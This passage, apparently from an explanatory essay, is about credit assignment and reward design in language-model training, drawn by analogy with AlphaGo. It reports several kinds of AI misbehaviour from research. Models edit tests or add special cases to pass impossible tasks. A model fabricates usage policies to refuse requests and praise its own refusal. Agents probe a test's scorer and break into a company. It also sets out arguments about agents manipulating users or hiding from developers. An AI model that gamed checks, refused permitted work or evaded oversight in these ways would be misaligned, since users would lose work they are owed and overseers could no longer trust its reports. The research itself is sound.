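where r_i is the reward for answer i, m is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group has four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each incorrect one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The table shows how these advantages change with the number of correct answers.

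| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of an incorrect answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A correct answer counts for more when the model usually fails, just as AlphaGo got more credit for winning from a bad position once its training used z − v(s). The group's mean reward replaces v(s) because it is a playout estimate of the model's chance of solving the question, though only from the start of the answer. If all four answers are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

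### The same credit for every token

Training computes one advantage for each answer and applies it to every token in that answer. Suppose a correct answer is 5,000 tokens long, and 1,000 of those tokens follow an approach that the model later abandons. Training makes those 1,000 tokens more likely too. Such misplaced credit tends to average out, as with the blunders in games that AlphaGo won, but only over many answers.

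If the only reward comes at the end of an answer, treating each token as a separate decision gives exactly the same update as treating the whole answer as one decision, because the reward still to come is the same from every token. Eric Jang made this correction in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (2026), after suggesting in his podcast interview that treating tokens separately makes this training noisier. If there were a reward for each token, treating tokens separately would be less noisy, because a token could no longer get credit for rewards that came before it. But nobody has a good way to set those rewards; whether code passes its tests, for example, depends on the whole program.

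Longer answers also make the update noisier. The update sums one term per token, and the variance of a sum includes a covariance for every pair of terms. An answer of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs, and one of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million, so in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the length.

### Scoring steps with playouts

A language model can continue from any point in a solution, just as a Go program can play on from any position. We can estimate the value of a partial solution by having the model finish it several times and counting the correct answers. The following invented example uses eight continuations from each point.

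| Solution so far | Correct continuations out of 8 | Estimated value | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Question only | 5 | 0.625 | |
| Step 1 | 6 | 0.750 | +0.125 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |

The error is very probably in step 2, and nobody had to read the solution to find it. The drop from 6 to 1 is more than three times its standard error, whereas the rise from 5 to 6 could easily be chance.

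This method takes a lot of computation. A solution with 20 steps needs 160 continuations, and a group of 16 such solutions needs 2,560. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues avoided repeating this computation throughout training. They used playouts to label steps in advance, then trained a second model, called a process reward model, to predict the labels. Under one of their labelling rules, a step was good if at least one continuation reached the right answer. Step 2 in the table would be good under that rule, but would score only 0.125 under their other rule, which used the fraction of continuations that were correct.

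Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues took the opposite approach in *VinePPO* (2024), replacing the value network with new playouts run during training. They found that the usual value networks were barely better than chance at picking the better of two alternative steps.

As in Go, the estimate depends on who continues from that point, so the correct first step of a difficult solution can get a low score because the model can't complete the rest.

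### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects developed, gives the reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. If a model does the judging, the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking), and the developers have to keep retraining the judge.

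Playouts use only final answers, so they remove the need to judge each step directly. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem about potentials also suggests a partial answer to reward hacking. Suppose every step earns its estimated value as a reward. The model could add ten harmless steps that restate the question and earn 0.75 for each, or 7.5 in total, compared with 1 for a correct answer. If each step instead earns only the change in value, the ten extra steps earn nothing. Provided the potential ends at 0, wrong step scores can't change which way of answering is best, but they could slow learning, and producing them takes computing time.

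DeepSeek's main training method also has no value model. The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a value model that is often about as large as the language model. Guo and colleagues considered the value model's task inherently difficult when the only reward comes at the end. Long answers make it harder because the language model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

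They compared the two methods on maths problems, using a smaller model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse with λ set to 0.95, a common default, but nearly matched DeepSeek's method with λ = 1. λ works much as it does in temporal-difference learning. At 0.95, the final result has a direct weight of only 0.95^100, or 0.6%, in the credit for a token 100 tokens earlier, and the value model's estimates provide most of the rest. At 1, the final result counts in full for every token, and the value model only provides the baseline to subtract from it.

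PPO therefore did better when it relied less on the value model's judgement of unfinished answers. This supports DeepSeek's doubts about the value model it trained, but one comparison on a smaller model can't rule out the possibility of training a better value model.

### Sutskever's case for a value function

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company SSI, expects value functions to become useful for language models. In his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he described the usual training much as Jang does. A model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then.

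Sutskever compared this with chess, where a player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and that the preceding moves were probably bad too. Similarly, a model that has followed a line of reasoning for a thousand steps might conclude that the line is unpromising. It could then use temporal-difference learning to lower its estimate for the decision that started the line, long before it has a final answer.

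Patel raised DeepSeek's objection that partial answers are hard to evaluate because models change direction. Sutskever replied that the objection showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". A partial answer still has a meaningful value if the model later revises it, because that value is an average over everything the model might write next, including its corrections.

Later corrections do make mistakes harder to detect, however. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of solving a problem, then makes a mistake that would ruin the solution if uncorrected. If the model catches 80% of such mistakes and then does as well as before, its chance falls only to 0.8 × 75% = 60%. Eight playouts from each point, before and after the mistake, are usually enough to detect a fall from 75% to 12.5%. For a fall to 60%, even 76 playouts from each point make the expected difference only about twice its standard error.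 A value network would likewise need many examples to learn such small differences.

Reasoning also has nothing equivalent to counting material in chess. A failing proof is therefore more like a weak group in Go, which a program has to learn to recognize from finished games.

Sutskever thinks that anything a model can learn with a value function it can also learn without one, "just more slowly". This fits DeepSeek's results, since R1-Zero improved greatly from final rewards alone. His view also implies that value functions should help most on tasks that take a model days, because each final result takes so long to produce.

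In November 2025, Sutskever thought value functions did not play a prominent role in training language models, though he said some developers might already be using them. In May 2026, Jang still described giving the full answer a single score as the normal practice. Companies publish few details of how they train their strongest models, so their internal practices may differ from both accounts.

### Why AlphaGo's search doesn't carry over directly

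AlphaGo Zero's search found better moves than its network suggested, and the network then learned to suggest them. DeepSeek tried to do the same for language with Monte Carlo tree search. Guo and colleagues found that text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and that limiting how many the search considered could leave it stuck on poor ones. The search also needed a value model to choose between partial answers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the value model was so hard to train that the language model couldn't keep improving through search.

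Jang gave a related explanation on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In Go, the value network reliably shortens the search, and there are few enough legal moves that the program can try the same one repeatedly. AlphaGo Zero chose which moves to explore partly by counting how often it had tried each one. A language model is unlikely to write the same thought twice. After 1,600 simulations, it might have 1,600 different sentences, each tried once, and the counts wouldn't show which was best.

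Searching over single tokens would produce repeated visits, but searching 20 tokens ahead would cover only about a sentence. Jang also thought AlphaGo's rule for choosing moves might be too greedy for reasoning. It could favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't help solve the problem.

He did not rule out tree search for language models. He thought mathematics suited it better than, say, a business negotiation, because mathematics has a more rigid structure in which one can go back and compare different paths. Language models do something similar without a separate search program when they try one approach in their reasoning and then go back to try another. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training and included more of this backtracking, although nobody rewarded it for length or for checking its work.

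### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof successfully applied an AlphaZero-style search to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language, so a computer can check them (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025).

At each step, AlphaProof receives a list of the available facts and the goals left to prove. It proposes a tactic, a short command such as one that introduces a new number or splits the goal into cases. Lean runs the tactic and, if it succeeds, returns the new list. AlphaProof gets a reward of −1 for each tactic, so it earns more for shorter proofs. The value of an unfinished proof is therefore minus the estimated number of tactics remaining. If the proof splits into two parts that need 3 and 7 more tactics, the value is −7, because only the longer part counts.

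AlphaProof uses a network with 3 billion weights to suggest tactics and estimate this value, and a tree search uses both. The network first learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs. For the main stage of training, a language model translated roughly a million ordinary maths problems into 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the attempts that succeeded.

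At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, together reached a silver-medal score, though AlphaProof needed days of computation.

Both learning and search contributed to AlphaProof's results. After training, it could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, which earlier versions couldn't match even with far more search. Increasing the search from two minutes to twelve hours on one of Google's TPU chips raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points on two sets of difficult problems. Training the network further on variants of each problem added another 15 points.

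AlphaProof shows that tree search can work even when the number of possible moves is large. Each move is a tactic, a proof step written as text, so there is no fixed list of legal moves as there is in Go. The program samples a limited number of tactics from its network and tries more of them along important lines.

Formal states make the rest of the problem easier. Lean's list of facts and goals contains what AlphaProof needs to continue a proof, without the abandoned ideas and different wordings in an ordinary answer. One tactic also usually advances a proof much further than one token does, so a proof takes fewer decisions.

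Lean is also an exact checker. It rejects any tactic that it can't carry out, and it verifies the finished proof. If the value network misjudges a position, AlphaProof may waste time or fail to find a proof, but Lean won't accept an invalid one.

Lean doesn't check whether a step is useful. A program could rewrite an equation and then reverse the change, and both steps would be valid. A valid tactic, like a legal move in Go, may not help, so AlphaProof still has to learn which tactics bring the proof closer to completion.

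### Passing the check without solving the task

Even Lean only checks a proof against a formal statement. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, Lean can verify a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because Hubert and colleagues could still use them as practice problems. For the test problems, they relied on formal statements written by people.

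Most verifiers do not check every step. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and a verifier that compares only final answers would give full credit. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of DeepSeek's training data because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. Their science questions were multiple-choice with four to eight options, so a random guess had a 12.5% to 25% chance of earning the reward.

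Tests for computer programs have gaps too. A function meant to sort any list can pass three tests by storing the three expected answers. DeepSeek made its own tests for 7,655 competition problems because the original tests weren't public. It had a language model write programs that generated test inputs, then used correct human solutions to remove invalid tests. It kept the remaining tests that exposed errors in incorrect solutions. These tests were chosen to catch mistakes people had already made, but a model in training may find a different way to pass.

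Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured how often models take such shortcuts in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They changed the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass meant the model had broken them, for example by editing the tests or adding a special case. On one set of tasks based on real software problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the time. A model can therefore have a high pass rate without having done any of the tasks as instructed. The result doesn't show how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, which can usually be solved honestly.

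If passing the tests is the reward, training reinforces these shortcuts along with real solutions. Better credit assignment would not help, and could make the model learn the shortcuts faster.

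## Tasks where no program can check success

No program can test whether a summary is fair or whether advice about changing careers is good. Companies still train language models on such tasks, using judgements of finished answers made by people or by another model. Go seems to give a reason to expect this to work, because Go programs also learned something that nobody could write down.

### The argument from Go

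The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody could write down what makes a Go position good.
2. Programs learned it anyway, from examples.
3. Nobody can write down what makes advice good.
4. Therefore programs can learn that from examples too.

The first two steps are true, but the examples in Go were finished games, and the rules gave the exact result of each one. In step 3, nobody can write down the result itself. Step 4 therefore depends on a supply of correctly labelled examples, which was available for Go but isn't for advice.

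AlphaGo Zero's developers could generate as many training examples from self-play as they could pay to compute, and these examples corrected the network's mistakes. If the network overrated a type of position, the program played toward it and lost, and training then lowered the estimate. Self-play rarely produced the ring-shaped groups of stones that opponents later used to beat KataGo, but the rules still determined who won games containing them.

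Suppose training rewards a model for people's approval instead of for winning a game. If confident wrong answers convince the judges, a model that drifts towards such answers earns more reward, and training pushes it further in that direction, with no lost games to correct it.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. People can often recognize good work that they couldn't define, and a network can learn to predict their judgements. The network learns what people approve of when they see it, and researchers can partly measure how far that differs from what people want.

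### Turning comparisons into a reward

A reward model needs examples of human judgement. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people which of two results they preferred, because they found that people compare more consistently than they score. To get a reward from these choices, they used the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each result a score r and predicts that a person will prefer A to B with probability

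P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The regression that recovered the values of the chess pieces from game results used the same curve. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. On that scale, a difference of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 rating points.

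Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. If the model scores A higher by 1 and the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its predictions. The scores of such reward models are therefore meaningful only among answers to the same question, which *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists as one of the models' weaknesses. A win in Go counts as +1 in every game, but two essays on different subjects that both score 3 needn't be equally good.

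The formula also doesn't distinguish people who are unsure from people who disagree. If 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, the fitted difference in scores is 1, the same as if all 100 were unsure and each chose A 73% of the time. A program that maximizes the score will produce A for everyone.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari video games. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. A network learned to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour so that the clips' total rewards predicted the person's choices. Meanwhile, the program learned to maximize this reward, and its new behaviour supplied the next clips.

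In the best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The researchers made the 900 comparisons used in training themselves, which took less than an hour of their time. They thought it was unclear how to write a reward for a backflip by hand.

Nobody had a score for backflips, so the evidence for that result is a video. To measure how well the method worked, the researchers also used tasks that had a known reward and hid it from the program. On eight robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the program close to the performance of one trained on the real reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. With human feedback, the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same learning algorithm trained on the game's own score, because people unintentionally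 shaped the reward by giving credit for any progress towards overtaking a car.

These experiments make a good case for learning from judgements. A person who can't do, program or define a backflip can still tell which of two attempts is closer to one. The method is also cheap, since people judged less than 1% of what the program did. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues put the cost at about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing.

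The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In one test, the researchers collected all the feedback at the start of training. The reward model was therefore trained only on the program's clumsy early behaviour, and maximizing its reward led to odd results. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced extremely long rallies. When comparisons continued throughout training, people could see the new behaviour and mark it down. This correction is the method's closest equivalent to losing a game of Go, but it works only if people notice what is wrong. They can spot a failed backflip in two seconds, but are much more likely to miss a wrong dose in a well-written medical answer.

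### A rising score and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is heavily optimized against a fixed reward model. Paying people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

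One way to optimize is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The researchers measured how far this moves the model from its original behaviour by

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

and found that the gold score closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, with the original model's quality set to 0.

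| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, the best of 60,000 answers is about as good as the best of four, although its proxy score is much higher. Gao and colleagues chose their formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results with 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by the same formula with ln d in place of the last d.

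Ordinary random error doesn't easily explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. High proxy scores are then partly due to lucky noise, so each extra point on the proxy brings only half a point of quality on average, but quality still rises. For quality to fall, the errors must follow a different distribution or depend on the answers themselves. For example, the proxy may overrate a type of answer that was rare in its training data and that optimization makes common.

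Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. Penalizing the model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Developers could solve the problem by stopping training at the peak if they knew where it was. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they could check the gold model's score at any time. In a real training run, developers can readily check only the proxy score, which keeps rising after the peak. Gao and colleagues' experiment also measured how one model's scores depart from another's, which may differ from how a model's scores depart from human judgement. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers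 have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Grading by rubric

People are slow and expensive judges, so developers increasingly have a language model grade the answers. To make its grades less vague, they often give it a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

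reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain. An invented rubric gives an answer 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance and explaining why waiting is dangerous, 3 points for asking about earlier heart trouble, and 2 for mentioning pain that spreads to the arm. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

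*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking an answer against a known solution is the simplest kind of rubric reward, with one criterion that a program can test. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment that used exact checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions. The mixture did better than either kind of reward alone.

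In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the improvement under such rewards is real. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models from different companies check the same answers against the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. The table shows how much of the new credit all three rejected.

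| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the new credit the model received in each subject was undeserved. These figures are conservative because they count credit as undeserved only when all three models rejected the criterion.

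On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the last measurement, when it reached 0.316.

The graders' mistakes were mostly simple. In about a third of them, a criterion required two things and the grader gave credit for an answer that included only one. In the chest-pain example, an answer that mentions only the ambulance and the arm should earn 0.2, but a grader that overlooks the missing explanation awards 0.7. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in about the same proportions, but one seventh as often.

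A better grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After training with the strong grader, leading models chose the trained model's answers when they judged by the rubric, but chose the original model's answers when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model covered more points but did worse on factual accuracy, relevance and brevity. Training on a rubric that mostly rewards what an answer includes encourages a model to add claims and does little to discourage false ones. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so their choices don't prove that the answers got worse, but they do show that the rubric score isn't enough to tell whether the answers improved.

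### Graders that a model can fool

A grader that reasons before it gives a score might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design like Gao and colleagues'. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. They then used these smaller judges to train other language models.

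With the judges that scored immediately, the reward rose while the gold score fell, as in 2022. With the reasoning judges, the gold score rose too and stayed high. The researchers had to read the answers to discover that the model was getting these high scores by refusing the request. It claimed that the request broke a usage policy, which it made up to fit, and added its own assessment praising the refusal.

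The trick also worked on a judge that had not been used in training. In a public test of creative writing judged by GPT-4.1, a small model trained this way won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several of the leading models of 2025. Its answers relied on an invented policy, which nobody who asks for a story wants. The researchers had already added instructions to the judges' prompt to guard against manipulative answers.

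Testing the judges beforehand would have revealed little of this. Both kinds of small judge agreed with the gold judge to a fairly similar degree on a fixed set of answers, but had very different effects in training. Similarly, KataGo's accuracy on ordinary positions gave little indication that it was vulnerable to the ring attack.

A model finds such answers by trial and error during training, but an agent can also study its scorer directly. OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, and METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

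To measure how often graders are wrong, researchers use mathematics, where they can check the answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that graders without access to the right answer judge whether a solution is plausible. In its tests, they accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. This fell to 1.2% when a grader had to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate's. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which used school maths problems, the answers that fooled the graders were ordinary wrong solutions rather than clever exploits. Having the correct answer doesn't always help a weak grader. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a small grader that was given the true answer to every problem. The model in training still raised its score by adding unnecessary brackets and formatting tags,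 while its accuracy peaked early.

Having the grader answer the question before grading helps a lot when the grader can solve the problem. It helps much less with career advice, where the grader's own answer is one more opinion. Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the errors persisted with both stronger graders and groups of graders. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when graders shared a doubt about some kind of question, the model they trained learned to refuse such questions, even when it could have answered correctly. Using a jury of graders didn't prevent this.

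Other proposals make the grader harder to exploit. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the rubrics and repairs them before training starts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* aims for a calibrated grader, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Each of these methods can bring a grader's scores closer to those of a better grader. But *Rubric Dropout* measures its success with a stronger grader, and says that this grader's scores aren't ground truth.

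### Amplification: search without a winner

If nobody can supply the missing result, perhaps a better judge could take its place. In October 2017, the month AlphaGo Zero appeared, Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* suggested how to build such a judge. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the better moves that its search found. Christiano proposed that a judge could learn from better judgements in the same way, and called the step that improves the judgements amplification.

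Suppose a model can answer simple questions fairly well but may give a poor answer when asked whether a friend should retrain as a nurse. It can split that question into smaller ones, such as what the training costs, how nurses describe the work and what the friend dislikes about their current job. It answers each separately and combines the answers. The developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model can handle harder sub-questions in the next round.

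Christiano's reason for this approach was that nobody knows where to get a reward that faithfully tracks what people care about. Instead of such a reward, amplification needs a model that starts with roughly the right aims and a way for it to think longer without spoiling them. He didn't suggest using AlphaGo's search for this, because a search that pursues a simple goal in the real world would not preserve those aims.

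Charlie Steiner commented on the post that in Go, unlike in amplification, "eventually someone actually wins the game". He withdrew part of his comment because he had misread how the proposal worked, but Christiano accepted this point and agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. Another reader thought that amplification was grounded too, because the chain of questions has to end with answers given without further help. Steiner replied that even a simulated game between bad players has a winner, so the program learns something from it that it doesn't learn from a chain of answers.

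Errors can build up over repeated rounds of training. Suppose each round introduces a mistake into 2% of the answers that were still right, and later rounds treat those mistakes as correct. After 20 rounds, about 33% of the answers are wrong (1 − 0.98²⁰). But longer thinking may also uncover old mistakes. If every round corrects half of them, the share of wrong answers levels off at about 4%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether amplification removes errors faster than training adds them. Matches against an older version can test this in Go, but advice has no equivalent test, and the model's own confidence is poor evidence.

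### Debate: a game with a human referee

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different way to strengthen the judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person picks the winner, and the winner gets the reward. This turns an open question into a two-player game like Go, with the person's verdict as the outcome, so the systems can learn it by self-play.

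The hope behind debate is that refuting a false claim is easier than defending one. If one side says that most people who retrain as nurses find work within a year, the other can point to the weakest figure behind the claim, so the judge has to check only that figure instead of the whole argument. In an idealized mathematical version where both sides argue perfectly, this lets a judge with limited computing power settle questions far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

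The proposal included only a basic experiment, on images of handwritten digits. It also left open the possibility that the honest side might need an impossible amount of computation to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest side can win in a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many.

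Experiments with real judges give debate some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. On related topics, however, the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was too uncertain to count as evidence. Weaker AI models acting as judges did not correct themselves in this way, which is a problem if AI judges are to replace people in training.

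Hearing both sides appears to matter for the judge. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), earlier experiments gave judges a single adviser, who argued for an assigned answer that was right only half the time. The stronger the adviser, the more often the judges agreed and the less accurate they became. Debate adds an opponent, but this may not be enough when the debaters are far stronger than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight. Debate worked best at a given difference in strength, but all four worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

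Researchers can report these accuracies because they chose questions with known answers. For a question that nobody can answer, they have to assume debate helps about as much as it did on the test questions, because they could not distinguish a correct verdict from one based on a persuasive falsehood that the judges missed.

### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who warned against rewarding captures in a textbook he co-wrote, want to rely less on judges. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. A model trained this way can't discover a strategy that is better than the expert realizes, because the expert will mark it down. AlphaGo didn't have this limit, since an odd-looking move earned full reward if it led to a win.

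"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes training agents on grounded rewards, which are based on the consequences of an agent's actions. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a language tutor from exam results. People can also provide grounded rewards, for example by rating a cake after eating it. An expert's rating of the recipe isn't grounded, because the expert is only predicting how the cake will turn out.

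Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network choose and combine measurements into a reward, since no single measurement captures what a user wants. For a request for better fitness, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The system would then adjust the network according to the user's satisfaction, optimizing the measurements at one level and the user's feedback at a higher one. Silver and Sutton think that such a system could correct a bad reward step by step. For example, if it began making far too many paperclips, it would change the reward in response to signs of human concern before production used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", as is also true when people set goals for one another.

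For some tasks, grounded rewards would supply the missing check on success. If the aim is a stronger material, a machine can measure the force needed to break a sample, which is close to what the engineer wants to know. Other aims are harder because measurements cover only part of them. An exam tests some of a person's ability to speak Spanish, and a step counter records very little about their health.

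Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement-learning agents safe motives, replied within weeks in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future systems will probably learn from experience, but disagrees that this plan would control them. An agent rewarded for its user's step count could strap the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user into giving good feedback.

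Byrnes doesn't think the second level of learning helps. Suppose it can choose any weighting of 100 measurements as the reward. If every such reward would lead a very capable agent to do something terrible, choosing carefully among them won't prevent that. He calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit".

His other argument is about the value function, which an agent that plans ahead uses to choose between plans because it hasn't yet received the reward. A Go program that overrates a plan only loses a game. But if an agent overrates a plan to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward, correcting the estimate after it has acted is too late.

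Silver and Sutton rely on people noticing a bad reward and changing it. Byrnes accepts that this works now and expects it to keep working for a while. If developers see a boat going in circles, for example, they can edit the reward and train again. He predicts that this will fail once an agent can foresee that its developers will interfere and can plan around them, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he also doubts that using other AI systems to supervise such agents would help. He thinks a solution probably exists, but that nobody has found it yet.

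Neither side has tested its case on the kind of agent they are arguing about. Byrnes's claim that agents will exploit their measurements has the most evidence, including the boat that never finished its race and the models that invented policies to please a grader. His prediction of catastrophe also depends on assumptions about how capable the agents will become and whether anyone will find a safe reward first. Silver and Sutton are right that a reward people can revise is safer than a fixed one, but people can revise it only if they notice a fault while they still control the agent.
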